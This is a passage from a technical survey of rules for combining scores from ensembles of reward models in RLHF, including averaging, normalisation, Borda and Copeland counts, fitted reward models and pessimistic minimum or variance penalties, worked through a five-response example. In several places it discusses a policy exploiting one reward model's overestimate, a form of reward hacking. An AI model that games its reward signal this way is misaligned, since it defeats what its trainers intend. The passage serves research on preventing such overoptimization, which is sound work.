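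Peitler and Schlag's other solution is to rescale over every option that could conceivably arise, which keeps the order of A, B and C fixed whatever the search finds. This is difficult for reward models because nobody knows the highest score M1 could give any text. If the members stand for people, 0–1 rescaling also faces an ethical objection, because it treats the distance from worst to best as equal for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether it is fair to treat someone content with cheap food as no better served than someone satisfied only by caviar.

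Standard deviations also depend on how often each response appears. In a group with one A, one B and three copies of C, GDPO's scores put B first. The policy generates the group, so the relative weight of the reward models shifts as training makes some responses more common.

The cycle can return when each group has only two responses. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two scores. If a developer does this separately for each reward model, each model gets one equal vote, and the sum is a majority vote. Training then favours A over B, B over C, and C over A.

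### Does separate normalisation help?

Liu, Dong and colleagues found that GDPO beat GRPO in most of their comparisons. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, it averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it formatted 80.7% of its outputs correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. *Arena-T2I Hard* reports that training on one reward alone made the other worse, while GDPO raised the prompt-faithfulness score by 10.5% and the human-preference score by 3.5%.

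Hu and colleagues got weaker results for GDPO on programming tasks, where it roughly tied with GRPO at three model sizes and led by 1.6 percentage points at the largest. Their method keeps the plain sum of the rewards and changes only the common divisor, which it computes from the correlations between them. It had the best average at all four sizes and beat GRPO by 4.2 points at the largest. At least on these tasks, a better step size helped more than putting the rewards on equal scales.

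Putting rewards on the same scale can do harm if some matter more than others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, describes four attempts with GDPO and its variants, none of which beat the existing baseline. It attributes the plain version's result to normalising five rewards separately, which diluted the signal for correct answers. This is weak evidence, since one of the other attempts ran out of memory, but the explanation is plausible because normalisation gives a trivial formatting check as much influence as correctness unless the developer weights them differently.

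Changing the weights doesn't always fix this. In Liu, Dong and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, cutting the weight on a length limit from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often responses broke the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. On AIME, a set of competition problems, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%, though more of its responses ran over the limit. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) likewise normalises each reward separately, but adds prompt-dependent gates and a veto against reward hacking.

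Most of the rewards in the language-model experiments were automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests, so the results provide little evidence about an ensemble of learned reward models that score the same quality differently.

### One large error is enough

On the raw scores, D beats A by 21 to 17 as soon as the search finds it. M2 and M3 both rank D last of the five responses, but M1's score for D outweighs theirs. Any M1 score above 14 would have put D ahead of A. Coste and colleagues point out more generally that the mean doesn't stop a policy from exploiting a single member that overestimates a response, even if all the others are accurate.

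If D and E each make up one in a thousand responses, a best-of-1,000 search on the mean returns E about 63% of the time, D about 23% and A the rest. In reinforcement learning, the damage depends on β. For example, ignoring E, if A makes up a third of the starting policy's responses, the optimal policy still produces A almost 90 times as often as D at β = 1, but produces D about 1,850 times as often as A at β = 0.1.

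With scores rescaled to 0–1, M1 can give D at most one point, however high the raw score. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives this as a reason to normalise, since it prevents one participant from outweighing the rest by reporting enormous numbers. But an extreme score still leaves M1 with almost no influence over the other options. If M1 gave D 1,800 points, its rescaled scores for A, B and C would all be close to zero, and M2 and M3 would decide among them.

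Dividing by the standard deviation offers less protection than the table suggests. D comes last in a group of four because its score raises M1's standard deviation. In a group with fifty copies each of A, B and C and one copy of D, that score barely raises the standard deviation, and D comes first with 0.29 against 0.20 for A.

Another approach is to reduce the value of very high scores before adding. Wang and colleagues subtract the score of a reference response, r_ref, and replace each member's score r by

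log(1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))).

This rises almost point for point with r far below the reference and is nearly flat far above it. If the members' judgements are independent once the prompt and response are given, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good by every member's standard, where "good" means preferred to the reference. With a reference score of 5 for each member, the totals are −3.4 for A, −3.3 for B, −2.7 for C and −7.1 for D. C wins because no member scores it far below the reference. The zero points matter again because the curve isn't a straight line, so the developer has to choose the reference carefully. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on each prompt.

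### Unequal ranges in rubric scoring

The same problem arises when one judge scores a response against a list of criteria (a rubric) and the developer averages the scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as the difference between the average score of responses that meet it and the average score of those that don't. A criterion on which the judge is decisive has a large gain, so it counts for more in the average even if all the weights are equal.

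Giving every criterion the same gain can make rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues did this using the true labels, with Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. This happened because a criterion with a small gain often has a small signal relative to its noise. Dividing by the gain magnifies both, so the least informative criteria add the most noise to the total. By analogy, stretching the scores of a reward model with a narrow range could have the same effect.

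The imbalance still caused mistakes. The raw scores ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when the unequal gains favoured the better response, and 86.4% when they favoured the worse one. To reduce these mistakes, Fan and colleagues clip extreme scores. For each group of responses, they split all the scores into a low and a high cluster, take the median of each, and move any score outside the range between the medians to the nearer median. This raised the share of perfectly ranked groups to 77.2%. With Qwen3.6-27B as the judge on a harder dataset, the share rose from 37.0% to 42.1%.

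Clipping also helped in training Mistral-7B with GRPO. The model scored 43.3 on a writing benchmark before training, 45.8 after training on the averaged raw scores and 52.2 after training on the clipped ones.

The example table contains too few scores for this method. With only A, B, C and D, the method puts M1's 18 in a high cluster by itself and sets the upper limit at 18, so D still wins. A rubric with thirty criteria would supply far more scores. A fixed limit of 10 would work here, since D would total 13 and A would win with 17, but a developer would have to know in advance that scores above 10 are suspect.

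### Why use the mean at all

The mean takes into account the size of each score difference, which a vote count discards. M3 scores C one point above A, which could easily be noise, while M1 scores A six points above C. If the units are comparable, it makes sense to give M1's difference more weight. Averaging also cancels part of the models' errors to the extent that the errors are independent. This helps most with small, common errors. A rare large error by one model, like M1's on D, is only divided by the number of models and can still decide the result.

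If the members stand for people, the argument for adding their scores comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. As Peitler and Schlag summarise it, if the group's preferences meet the standard conditions for rational choice under risk and respect unanimous preferences, then the group's score must be a weighted sum of the individual scores. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and the winner can depend on them. In the example, A wins when M1's weight is 1, B wins when it is a half, and C wins when it is a quarter.

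## Borda count and other rules that use only ranks

A rule that uses only rankings avoids the main weakness of averaging, because rankings don't depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling or halving M1's scores leaves the outcome the same. The best known such rule is the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in the eighteenth century. A response's Borda score is the number of other responses it beats, summed over the members. Dividing this score by the number of comparisons gives the response's average win rate, which puts the responses in the same order.

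If only A, B and C are available, M1 ranks A above two responses, M3 ranks it above one and M2 above none, so A gets 3 points. B and C also get 3 points, because each response beats one rival by 2 to 1 and loses to the other by 2 to 1. Borda count therefore doesn't settle this cycle, and the choice depends on the starting policy or on whatever else the search has found.

| Responses available | A | B | C | D | E |
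|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| A, B, C, D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | – |
| A, B, C, D, E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 11 |

Other rules that award points by position also tie A, B and C, but they can give a different result from Borda count once D is available. Borda count puts D last, whereas plurality, which counts only first places, gives one point each to B, C and D and none to A, because M1 now ranks D first instead of A.

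### What one extreme score can do

However high M1 scores D, it can only rank D first, which is worth 3 points in a group of four. M2 and M3 rank D last and give it 0 points. A best-of-1,000 search returned D about a quarter of the time when it used the mean score, but it almost never returns D when it uses Borda scores. It still returns E as often as it did with the mean, because all three models rank E above A, B and C.

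This protection fails if more members overrate the same response. If M2 also ranked D first, D would win with 6 points, against 4 each for A, B and C.

Borda count discards the sizes of the score gaps, and a developer can't reconstruct the average scores from the votes. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that no method can reliably recover a population's average reward from pairwise votes, even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited data. Once an annotator is nearly certain to prefer one response, a larger gap in reward barely changes the votes.

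Borda count also tends to favour responses that every member ranks reasonably well over responses that some members rank high and others rank low. Halpern and colleagues mention the standard complaint that this rewards blandness, and they report that Borda count's worst-case loss of average reward is larger than that of maximal lotteries.

### Training one reward model on the pooled votes

A developer can end up using Borda count without choosing it. Suppose each member votes on every pair of responses, and the developer trains a new reward model on the pooled votes with the Bradley-Terry formula. If the new model can give any response any score, it will rank the responses by their Borda scores.

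The proof, as Halpern and colleagues give it, takes only a few lines. Let p(y, z) be the share of members that rank y above z, with p(y, y) = 1/2, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Training minimizes

L = − average over all y and z of p(y, z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each score r(y) is zero. Working it out gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of p(y, z).

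The right-hand side is y's average win rate, which is its Borda score. The left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict for y. It equals f(r(y)), where f(t) is the average over z of σ(t − r(z)). Since f is strictly increasing and the same for every response, the rewards rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores.

The equation appears in Ernst Zermelo's work on ranking, published in 1929. It requires the developer to draw both responses in each comparison independently from the same distribution. If some responses come up more often than others, the fit ranks responses by their win rate against that distribution. The scores must also stay finite, which they don't if, for example, every member ranks one response above all the others. Developers usually keep them finite with a small penalty on large scores. Procaccia and colleagues show that this penalty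 adds a term λr(y) to the left side of the equation, where λ is the size of the penalty, so the order is still Borda's.

In the example, fitting the pooled votes on A, B, C and D gives A, B and C equal scores and puts D lower by log 2 (about 0.69) points. In reinforcement learning with β at 0.1, that gap cuts D's odds against each of the others by a factor of about 1,000. By contrast, training on the mean with the same β made D far more common than A.

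Under strong optimization, a small shift in preferences can break a tie such as the one between A, B and C and change which response the policy produces. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that without a KL penalty, training puts all the probability on the response with the highest Borda score. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the policy always produces it, but if that share drops to 49%, the policy switches entirely to the other. Moving a response up in someone's ranking never makes the policy less likely to produce it, but the policy doesn't represent groups in proportion to their size.

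### Majority labels and Condorcet winners

Borda count can reject a response that most members rank first. Suppose three members of a five-member ensemble rank the responses A, B, C like M1, and the other two rank them B, C, A like M2. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner. But B wins the Borda count with 7 points to A's 6, because two members rank A last and none rank B last.

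The result changes if a developer replaces all the votes on each pair with one label for the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems do this, treating the minority votes as noise. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the fitted model then ranks responses by the number of pairwise majority votes they win, known as the Copeland rule. The proof above still works, except that every p(y, z) between different responses is now 0 or 1. A Condorcet winner wins every pairwise majority vote, so it comes first, as A does in the five-member example. The responses in the example table's cycle still tie because each wins one majority vote.

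Xiao and colleagues use the same idea to explain why ordinary reward modelling works as well as it does, despite failing most of the standard conditions for a good voting rule. Because annotation is expensive, each comparison usually gets only one label, so every observed win rate is 0 or 1 and the Borda and Copeland orders coincide. If the labels contain a Condorcet winner, the fitted reward model ranks it first.

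This is reassuring only if the labels represent the whole group, and a single label per pair may not. Suppose we label each of the three pairs of A, B and C by picking one of M1, M2 and M3 at random, separately for each pair. Each label has a two-thirds chance of matching the majority. The labels form a cycle a third of the time. Otherwise they give a consistent ranking with a clear winner, but chance decides which response wins, and the new reward model would learn that result as if it were the group's preference. Since an ensemble of reward models can vote on every pair with little compute, there is no good reason to collect only one label per pair.

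### When the fitted model reverses a unanimous vote

If every member ranks one response above another, so does Borda count, because in each member's ranking the preferred response beats the other one and everything the other one beats. A fitted reward model is not guaranteed to do so, because it has to compute scores from features of the text and can't store a separate score for every possible response. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features, like the last layer of a typical reward model. They proved that the best-fitting weights can reverse a preference that all the voters share, both with the Bradley-Terry loss and with many others.

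Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a simple example with a single voter. Here it is with specific numbers:

| Response | Features | Voter's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Q | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| R | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The voter weights the two features 0.5 and 1, and so ranks the responses P, R, Q. The developer fits a reward whose two weights form a vector of length 1. The best fit has weights of about 1 and 0.06, and it ranks Q above R. P differs greatly from the other two on the first feature, so a large weight on that feature improves the fit on two comparisons. Q and R are so close together that ranking them in the wrong order barely worsens the fit.

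The weights need no explicit limit when several members disagree. A large gap on a disputed pair fits some votes well and others very badly, so the loss keeps the weights small.

More flexible models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it persists for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights, and they conjecture that it extends to transformers. Their proofs use worst-case constructions, so they don't show how often a trained reward model reverses a unanimous vote.

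For weighted sums, Hollender and Kraiczy show that the fit respects every unanimous preference if at least two voters differ and the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in all directions equally often. Rescaling the differences to equal length is easy, but covering all directions may require more comparisons. Even then, the fit can disagree with a consistent majority ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether that is a fault, since if the fit followed the majority exactly, a shift from 49% to 51% could reverse the whole reward.

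Another approach, proposed by Ge and colleagues, modifies the Copeland rule to respect unanimous preferences. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it, the method fills the ranking from the top. At each position it picks the remaining response with the most majority wins, provided some set of weights can produce the ranking so far without reversing a unanimous preference. The method only works if at least one set of weights respects all the unanimous preferences, and in real data there may be none.

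Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that requirement. Their method first deletes enough majority preferences to break every cycle, but never a unanimous one. It then looks for weights that satisfy the remaining preferences, and adds a small correction to a response's score where the weights alone can't. The total correction measures how far the features fall short of expressing the votes. The method can also choose weights that need as few corrections to the order as possible. New responses have no correction, so the developer scores them with the weights alone.

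They tested it on rankings from the Habermas Machine, a project in which people in groups of five each ranked four AI-written statements. The learned weights reversed 1.4% of the preferences that the method kept, compared with 17.5% for a Bradley-Terry fit. For unanimous preferences, the rates were 0.4% and 2.2%. They counted these reversals on the same comparisons they used for fitting, so we know that some weights respect most of the votes, but not how well those weights work on new responses. In the example table, the method would have to drop one of the three majorities arbitrarily.

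Replacing the ensemble with one fitted model creates the risk of reversing a unanimous vote. A developer who still has all the members can avoid this by ranking the sampled responses with each member and adding up the points.

### Near-duplicates

Borda scores computed directly still depend on which other responses are in the set. Suppose the search finds A′, a slight rewording of A that every member ranks just below A. A gains three points for ranking above A′, while C gains two and B gains one. A now wins with 6 points, ahead of C with 5, B with 4 and A′ with 3, even though nothing about A, B or C has changed and no member likes A′ best.

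Adding a copy of A can instead help C. If every member scored A and A′ exactly the same, and a tie counted as half a win, A and A′ would each have 4.5 points and C would win with 5. C beats A by 2 to 1, so each extra copy of A gives C another opponent that two of the three members rank below it.

Near-duplicates can also remove the protection against D. Suppose the search finds D and three variants of it, and every member ranks the variants directly below D, one after another. D gets 12 points and A, B and C get 11 each, because M1 ranks D above all six other responses, and M2 and M3 each rank it above its three variants. This matters because a policy that has learned to exploit one member will probably produce many versions of the same trick.

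Language models routinely produce near-duplicates because much of their probability is concentrated on a few answers in slightly different words. Procaccia and colleagues demonstrated the problem with descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, which also simulated the annotators. These annotators cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A standard reward model gave descriptions focused on romance the highest average score, but descriptions focused on art came first after the researchers added near-copies to the data.

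Their solution weights each response by how unusual it is. They represent each text as a point in space, and a response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. A response and its near-copy therefore split roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights, and the fitted model ranks responses by weighted win rate. In the Paris experiment, the average scores for the three topics stayed about the same whether or not the data contained near-copies. The case study doesn't show how common the problem is in practice, and the weights depend on how the developer represents the texts and which space the points are supposed to fill.

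When the voters are reward models, weighting alone doesn't stop a near-copy from changing the result. Suppose A, B and C each have a weight of one third, and a near-copy of A, called A′, then takes half of A's weight. If every reward model ranks A above A′, A's weighted win rate is 58%, against 50% for B and C, so A still wins. The theorem behind the method assumes that annotators are almost equally likely to prefer either of two near-copies, but a reward model prefers the same one every time, even if it scores that one only slightly higher.

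A developer can fix this by treating small score gaps as ties, which brings A, B and C back to 50% each. Another option is to turn each member's score gap into a Bradley-Terry probability, so that a tenth-point gap counts as about 52% of a vote. The result then depends on the size of the gaps, so it matters again whether the members' scales are comparable, although an extreme score still can't count for more than one vote. On A, B and C alone, these fractional votes give average win rates of 54% for A, 50% for B and 46% for C, the same order as the mean.

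### Candidates that come from the policy

During training, the responses that each sample competes against usually come from the policy, so the Borda scores depend on what the policy currently produces. If the policy produces A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, their win rates against its samples are

- A: 1/2 + (b − c)/6
- B: 1/2 + (c − a)/6
- C: 1/2 + (a − b)/6.

A does well when B is common and badly when C is common. Suppose the policy produces A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. C then has a win rate of 57%, A 50% and B 43%, so training makes C more likely. Once C is the most common response, B has the highest win rate, and once B is the most common, A does. The policy can keep moving around the cycle, a problem that self-play methods have to deal with.

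A developer can keep the target fixed by comparing every response with the same set of samples, such as outputs of the starting policy. Training a reward model once on pooled votes has much the same effect. The result then depends on that set. If it contains 60% A, 20% B and 20% C, C's score stays at 57% throughout training, and strong optimization produces a policy that outputs almost only C. Two of the three members prefer B to C, but B scores lower because the starting policy happened to produce so much A.

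Comparisons against a fixed reference set also become less informative as the policy improves. If every member ranks two new responses above everything in the set, both have a win rate of 100%, even if one is better. With a reference set of A, B and C, E would already have a win rate of 100%, so a better response that also beat all three would score no higher.

### Ranks in place of reward sizes

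Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, train a policy using the ranks of responses within each sampled group. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, is a variant of GRPO. It gives the highest-scoring response in a group an advantage of 2 and the lowest −2, and spaces the others evenly between them. In a group of eight, adjacent ranks differ by about 0.57. They argue that a reward model's rankings should be more reliable than the sizes of its score gaps because reward models are trained on comparisons.

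The experiments used one reward model at a time, not an ensemble. GPT-5 compared the outputs of policies trained with GOPO and GRPO for the same number of steps. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the GOPO policy won 52 to 61% of the comparisons on summarisation and 46 to 59% on chat, depending on the training step and the sampling temperature. It also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

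Some of that advantage may come from taking larger steps. Choi and colleagues calculate that with groups of eight, the random part of GOPO's gradient has about 1.7 times the variance of GRPO's, and they find that GOPO's KL divergence grows faster. After the same number of steps, the GOPO policy has therefore moved further from its starting point, so comparing the two policies at equal KL divergence would better test whether ranks are the more useful signal.

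A developer can easily extend the method to an ensemble by having each reward model rank the group and averaging the resulting advantages. This average is a Borda score on a different scale. In a group of A, B, C and D, the average advantage is 0.22 for each of A, B and C, and −0.67 for D.

One weakness is that the advantages always run from 2 to −2, even when the responses are nearly identical. Late in training, a single reward model might rank eight versions of the same answer by tiny, meaningless differences. Averaging the ranks from several models would cancel much of this noise if their errors were independent. But if they all slightly preferred longer answers, the averaged ranks would turn that small preference into a strong training signal.

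### Ranking whole policies

Borda count can also rank policies instead of individual responses. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia developed this in *Policy Aggregation* (2024) for settings where an agent takes a series of actions and several people have different reward functions. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so the set of all policies forms a geometric shape with a volume. A person's score for a policy is the share of that volume filled by policies they like less. The rule picks the policy with the highest total score. Multiplying someone's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant, does not change the scores.

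For a single prompt with A, B and C as the only responses, the possible policies form a triangle with one response at each corner. Each member ranks these policies by average score and gives each one points equal to the share of the triangle it ranks lower, so it can add at most 1 to a policy's total, however extreme its scores. A policy that always produces A gets a total of 1.67, and one that always produces B or C gets 1.50. The best policy produces A about 82% of the time and C the rest, for a total of 1.73. This method breaks the tie between the three responses because the members' rankings of mixtures depend on more than the order of those responses. For example, M3 scores A much closer to C than to B, so it ranks mixtures of A and C above most other policies.

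Alamdari and colleagues tested Borda count in a simulation with five warehouses, where an inspector could visit only one at a time. In one version, each of five people cared about a different warehouse, and their penalties for incidents were on different scales. Maximizing the sum of rewards nearly ignored one person. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well, was 0.44 with the sum and 0.02 with Borda count. When each person's outcome was scaled from 0 for their worst policy to 1 for their best, the geometric mean was 0.05 with the sum and 0.54 with Borda count.

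It is not known whether the best policy under this rule can be found efficiently. Alamdari and colleagues sampled 500,000 random policies to estimate how each person would rank them, then used integer programming to approximate the best policy. Their simulation had only 243 states. A language model has far too many possible responses for that approach, so a developer would first have to make a short list of responses or candidate policies, and the ranking would again depend on what was on the list.

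## Pessimistic aggregation: the lowest score and penalties for disagreement

Pessimistic rules lower a response's score when members disagree about it or when one of them scores it low. The aim is to stop a policy from exploiting one member's mistake, such as the 18 points that M1 gives D. Coste and colleagues tested the two best-known versions. The minimum rule gives each response the lowest score it gets from any member. The variance penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean,

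score = mean − λ × variance,

where the variance is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, and the developer chooses λ.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Variance | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 3, 4 | 5.67 | 9.56 | 3 |
| B | 7, 7, 2 | 5.33 | 5.56 | 2 |
| C | 4, 5, 5 | 4.67 | 0.22 | 4 |
| D | 18, 2, 1 | 7.00 | 60.67 | 1 |
| E | 12, 9, 8 | 9.67 | 2.89 | 8 |

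Among A, B and C, the minimum rule ranks C first, A second and B third, which overturns only the majority for B over C. It ranks D last because M3 gives D a score of 1, and a higher score from M1 wouldn't change that. Coste and colleagues point out that the minimum is safe as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the response. All three overestimate E, so E wins whenever the search finds it.

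With the variance penalty, the choice of λ decides where the cycle breaks.

| λ | Order of A, B and C | Majorities overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.083 | A, B, C | C over A |
| 0.083 to 0.107 | B, A, C | A over B, C over A |
| 0.107 to 0.125 | B, C, A | A over B |
| Above 0.125 | C, B, A | A over B, B over C |

D drops below A once λ exceeds about 0.026, so even a very small penalty rejects it. The winner within the cycle is much more sensitive to λ. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for best-of-n, which picks C here, and λ = 0.1 in one of their reinforcement learning comparisons, which picks B. When computing variance, many statistics packages divide the sum of squares by one less than the number of members, which multiplies the result by 1.5 for an ensemble of three. With λ = 0.1, that changes the winner from B to C.

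The right λ also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every member's scores doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so λ must be halved to keep the same ranking. The minimum rule has no such constant, and its ranking doesn't change when all members' scores are rescaled by the same factor.

The variance penalty also penalises unusually high scores, as well as low ones. If M1 raised its score for A from 10 to 11, A's penalised score at λ = 0.5 would fall from 0.89 to −0.33. With a large enough λ, the rule can reverse a unanimous preference. All three members score E above C, but C wins when λ is above 1.875. That is the better outcome here because E is a poor response, but the rule would do the same to a good response with the same scores. The minimum rule can't reverse a unanimous preference, because if every member scores one response higher than another, its lowest score is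 higher too.

### One formula for the mean, the minimum and the penalty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can change how much weight each member gets, in order to make a response look as bad as possible. The members start with equal weights, and the adversary pays β times the KL divergence for moving away from them. With k members, the response's score is the lowest value the adversary can reach:

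minimum over weights q of: sum of qᵢrᵢ + β × sum of qᵢ log(k qᵢ).

Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to the same constant, since the weights must add up to 1, makes qᵢ proportional to e^(−rᵢ/β). Members with low scores therefore gain weight. Substituting these weights back in gives the effective reward

r̃ = −β log(average over members of e^(−rᵢ/β)).

For A with β = 1, the adversary gives M2 73% of the weight and M3 27%, which leaves M1 with less than 0.1%. The reweighted score is 3.27, and adding the adversary's penalty of 0.51 gives an effective reward of 3.78.

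When β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from moving the weights, so the effective reward is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty nearly disappears and the effective reward approaches the lowest score. The effective reward never exceeds the lowest score by more than β log k, which is about 0.11 points for three members and β = 0.1.

The variance penalty comes from expanding the formula in powers of 1/β:

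r̃ = mean − variance/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

where κ₃ is the average cubed distance from the mean. If the possible scores follow a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero. The penalty is then exact, with λ = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues recommend this as a default value for λ, using the same β as in the KL penalty on the policy. They add that the two constants do different jobs and needn't be equal. In best-of-n sampling there is no KL penalty to take β from, so the developer has to choose it some other way.

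| Response | Lowest score | Exact, β = 5 | Penalty, λ = 0.1 | Exact, β = 1 | Penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4.87 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 0.89 |
| B | 2 | 4.74 | 4.78 | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| C | 4 | 4.64 | 4.64 | 4.55 | 4.56 |
| D | 1 | 3.41 | 0.93 | 1.79 | −23.33 |
| E | 8 | 9.40 | 9.38 | 8.77 | 8.22 |

In the cycle, the exact formula picks A when β is above about 3.6 and C when β is below that, but never B. The variance penalty picks B when β is between 4 and 6, because variance doesn't distinguish A's one unusually high score from B's one unusually low score, whereas the exact formula penalises the low score more.

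At β = 1, the penalty also puts A and D below every score the members gave them. D gets −23.33, although no member scores it below 1. This happens because a normal distribution has no lowest value, so the adversary can use scores far below 1 given D's mean and variance. Hahami and colleagues note that no weighting of the members can produce such a low reward.

They still suggest the penalty for small ensembles, because the later terms are hard to estimate from a few scores. With five members, even the variance has a typical error of about 71%. But a developer can calculate the exact formula from the members' scores without estimating those terms separately, and the result always lies between the lowest score and the mean. The formula tends to be too optimistic with a small ensemble, which may miss low scores that a larger one would contain. On this table, that seems a smaller problem than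 a reward of −23.

Each rule therefore assumes something different about how wrong the reward models might be. The mean assumes that their uncertainty doesn't matter, the variance penalty assumes that their errors are roughly normal, and the minimum assumes that whichever model gives a response the lowest score may be right.

The case for pessimism is that a policy searches for high scores and so tends to find the responses that some member overrates. Uncertainty alone does not justify it. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version without an adversary, β log(average of e^(rᵢ/β)), which has the opposite sign, so disagreement raises the reward. At β = 1 it gives D about 16.9 points, more than any other response.

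Reinforcement learning multiplies a response's starting probability by e^(r/β), and the aggregation methods differ in how they average the members' multipliers. With the exact pessimistic formula and the same β, the optimal policy uses the harmonic mean. Averaging the scores gives the geometric mean, and the Bayesian version gives the ordinary average. For D at β = 1, M1's multiplier is about 66 million, but the harmonic mean is only 6, compared with about 1,100 for the geometric mean and about 22 million for the ordinary average.

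Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the mean score unchanged and use the variance to penalize the policy more for changing the probability of responses that the members disagree about. In a simulation with three responses, a policy that ignored the variance ended up worse than its starting point 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for one that used it. They prove that, under independent normal errors, their method is never more likely to end up below the starting policy than one that ignores the variance, given suitably matched limits on how far each policy can move. However, their method gains less when the reward estimates are accurate.

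### The worst score and the worst average

The phrase "worst case" can refer to two different objectives. One takes the lowest score for each response and trains the policy to maximise the average of those scores. The other calculates each member's average score for the whole policy and maximises the lowest of these averages:

- Response level: maximise the average over responses of minᵢ rᵢ(y).
- Policy level: maximise minᵢ of the average over responses of rᵢ(y).

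With A, B and C available and no KL penalty, the response-level objective always produces C, which guarantees an average of at least 4 from every member. The policy-level objective produces A with probability 5/41, B with probability 1/41 and C with probability 35/41, which gives every member an average of 197/41, or about 4.80. Mixing helps because M1, which scores C lowest, scores A and B much higher. Giving A and B a small probability therefore raises M1's average a lot and lowers the others' averages only slightly.

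No other mixture has a higher lowest score. If M1, M2 and M3 have weights of 8/41, 15/41 and 18/41, the weighted average score is 197/41, or about 4.80, for each of A, B and C. Every mixture of the three therefore has the same weighted average, so if one model's score for a mixture is above that average, another's must be below it.

The policy-level objective is less conservative because one member's high score for one response can make up for its low score for another. That also weakens the protection against D. With the scores in the table, D's weighted score is about 4.68, so the policy-level optimum leaves it out. But if M1 scored D above 18.6, D would enter the mixture. If M1 gave D 30 points, the best policy would produce D one time in 30 and C otherwise. The response-level minimum would still give D a score of 1.

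Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* that penalising each response separately is often too cautious, and that too much pessimism stops training from finding a good policy. Their method, AdvPO, uses one reward model and treats every plausible setting of its final layer as a member of an ensemble. It finds the setting under which the policy as a whole scores worst, then trains the policy to score well under that setting. They prove that this is less conservative than penalising each response separately.

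GPT-4 and human labellers compared the resulting policies. On summarisation, AdvPO won 67% of comparisons and lost 30% against a policy trained with the same uncertainty estimates but a separate penalty for each response. On a dialogue dataset, it won 36% and lost 24.5%. Part of this advantage probably comes from AdvPO also subtracting the score of a reference response. Without this subtraction, AdvPO lost to the full version by 74% to 17% on summarisation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of penalising the policy as a whole instead of each response.

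Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, also use a policy-level worst case, but measure each member's improvement over the starting policy:

maximise minᵢ (member i's average for the policy − its average for the starting policy) − β × KL.

Any constant added to a member's scores cancels out. With the scores in the table, this version does not resolve the cycle. If the starting policy produces only A, B and C, in any proportions, the best policy is the starting policy itself. Every mixture of the three has the same weighted average, so any change that raises one member's average lowers another's.

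Fisch and colleagues warn more generally that if the set of reward models is too varied, any change to the policy will lower some member's score, so training can hardly change it. If the set is too small, it may not contain a good approximation of the true reward. They recommend the smallest set that contains one, though a developer usually has no direct way to check whether a set does.

### Zero points, vetoes and good surprises

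The response-level minimum, unlike the mean, depends on each member's zero point. In the table below, "centred" means that each member's scores are shifted so that they average zero across A, B and C.

| Scores used | A | B | C | D | Winner among A, B, C | Winner among A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | C | C |
| M1 lowered by 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | A | A |
| M1 lowered by 10 | 0 | −3 | −6 | 1 | A | D |
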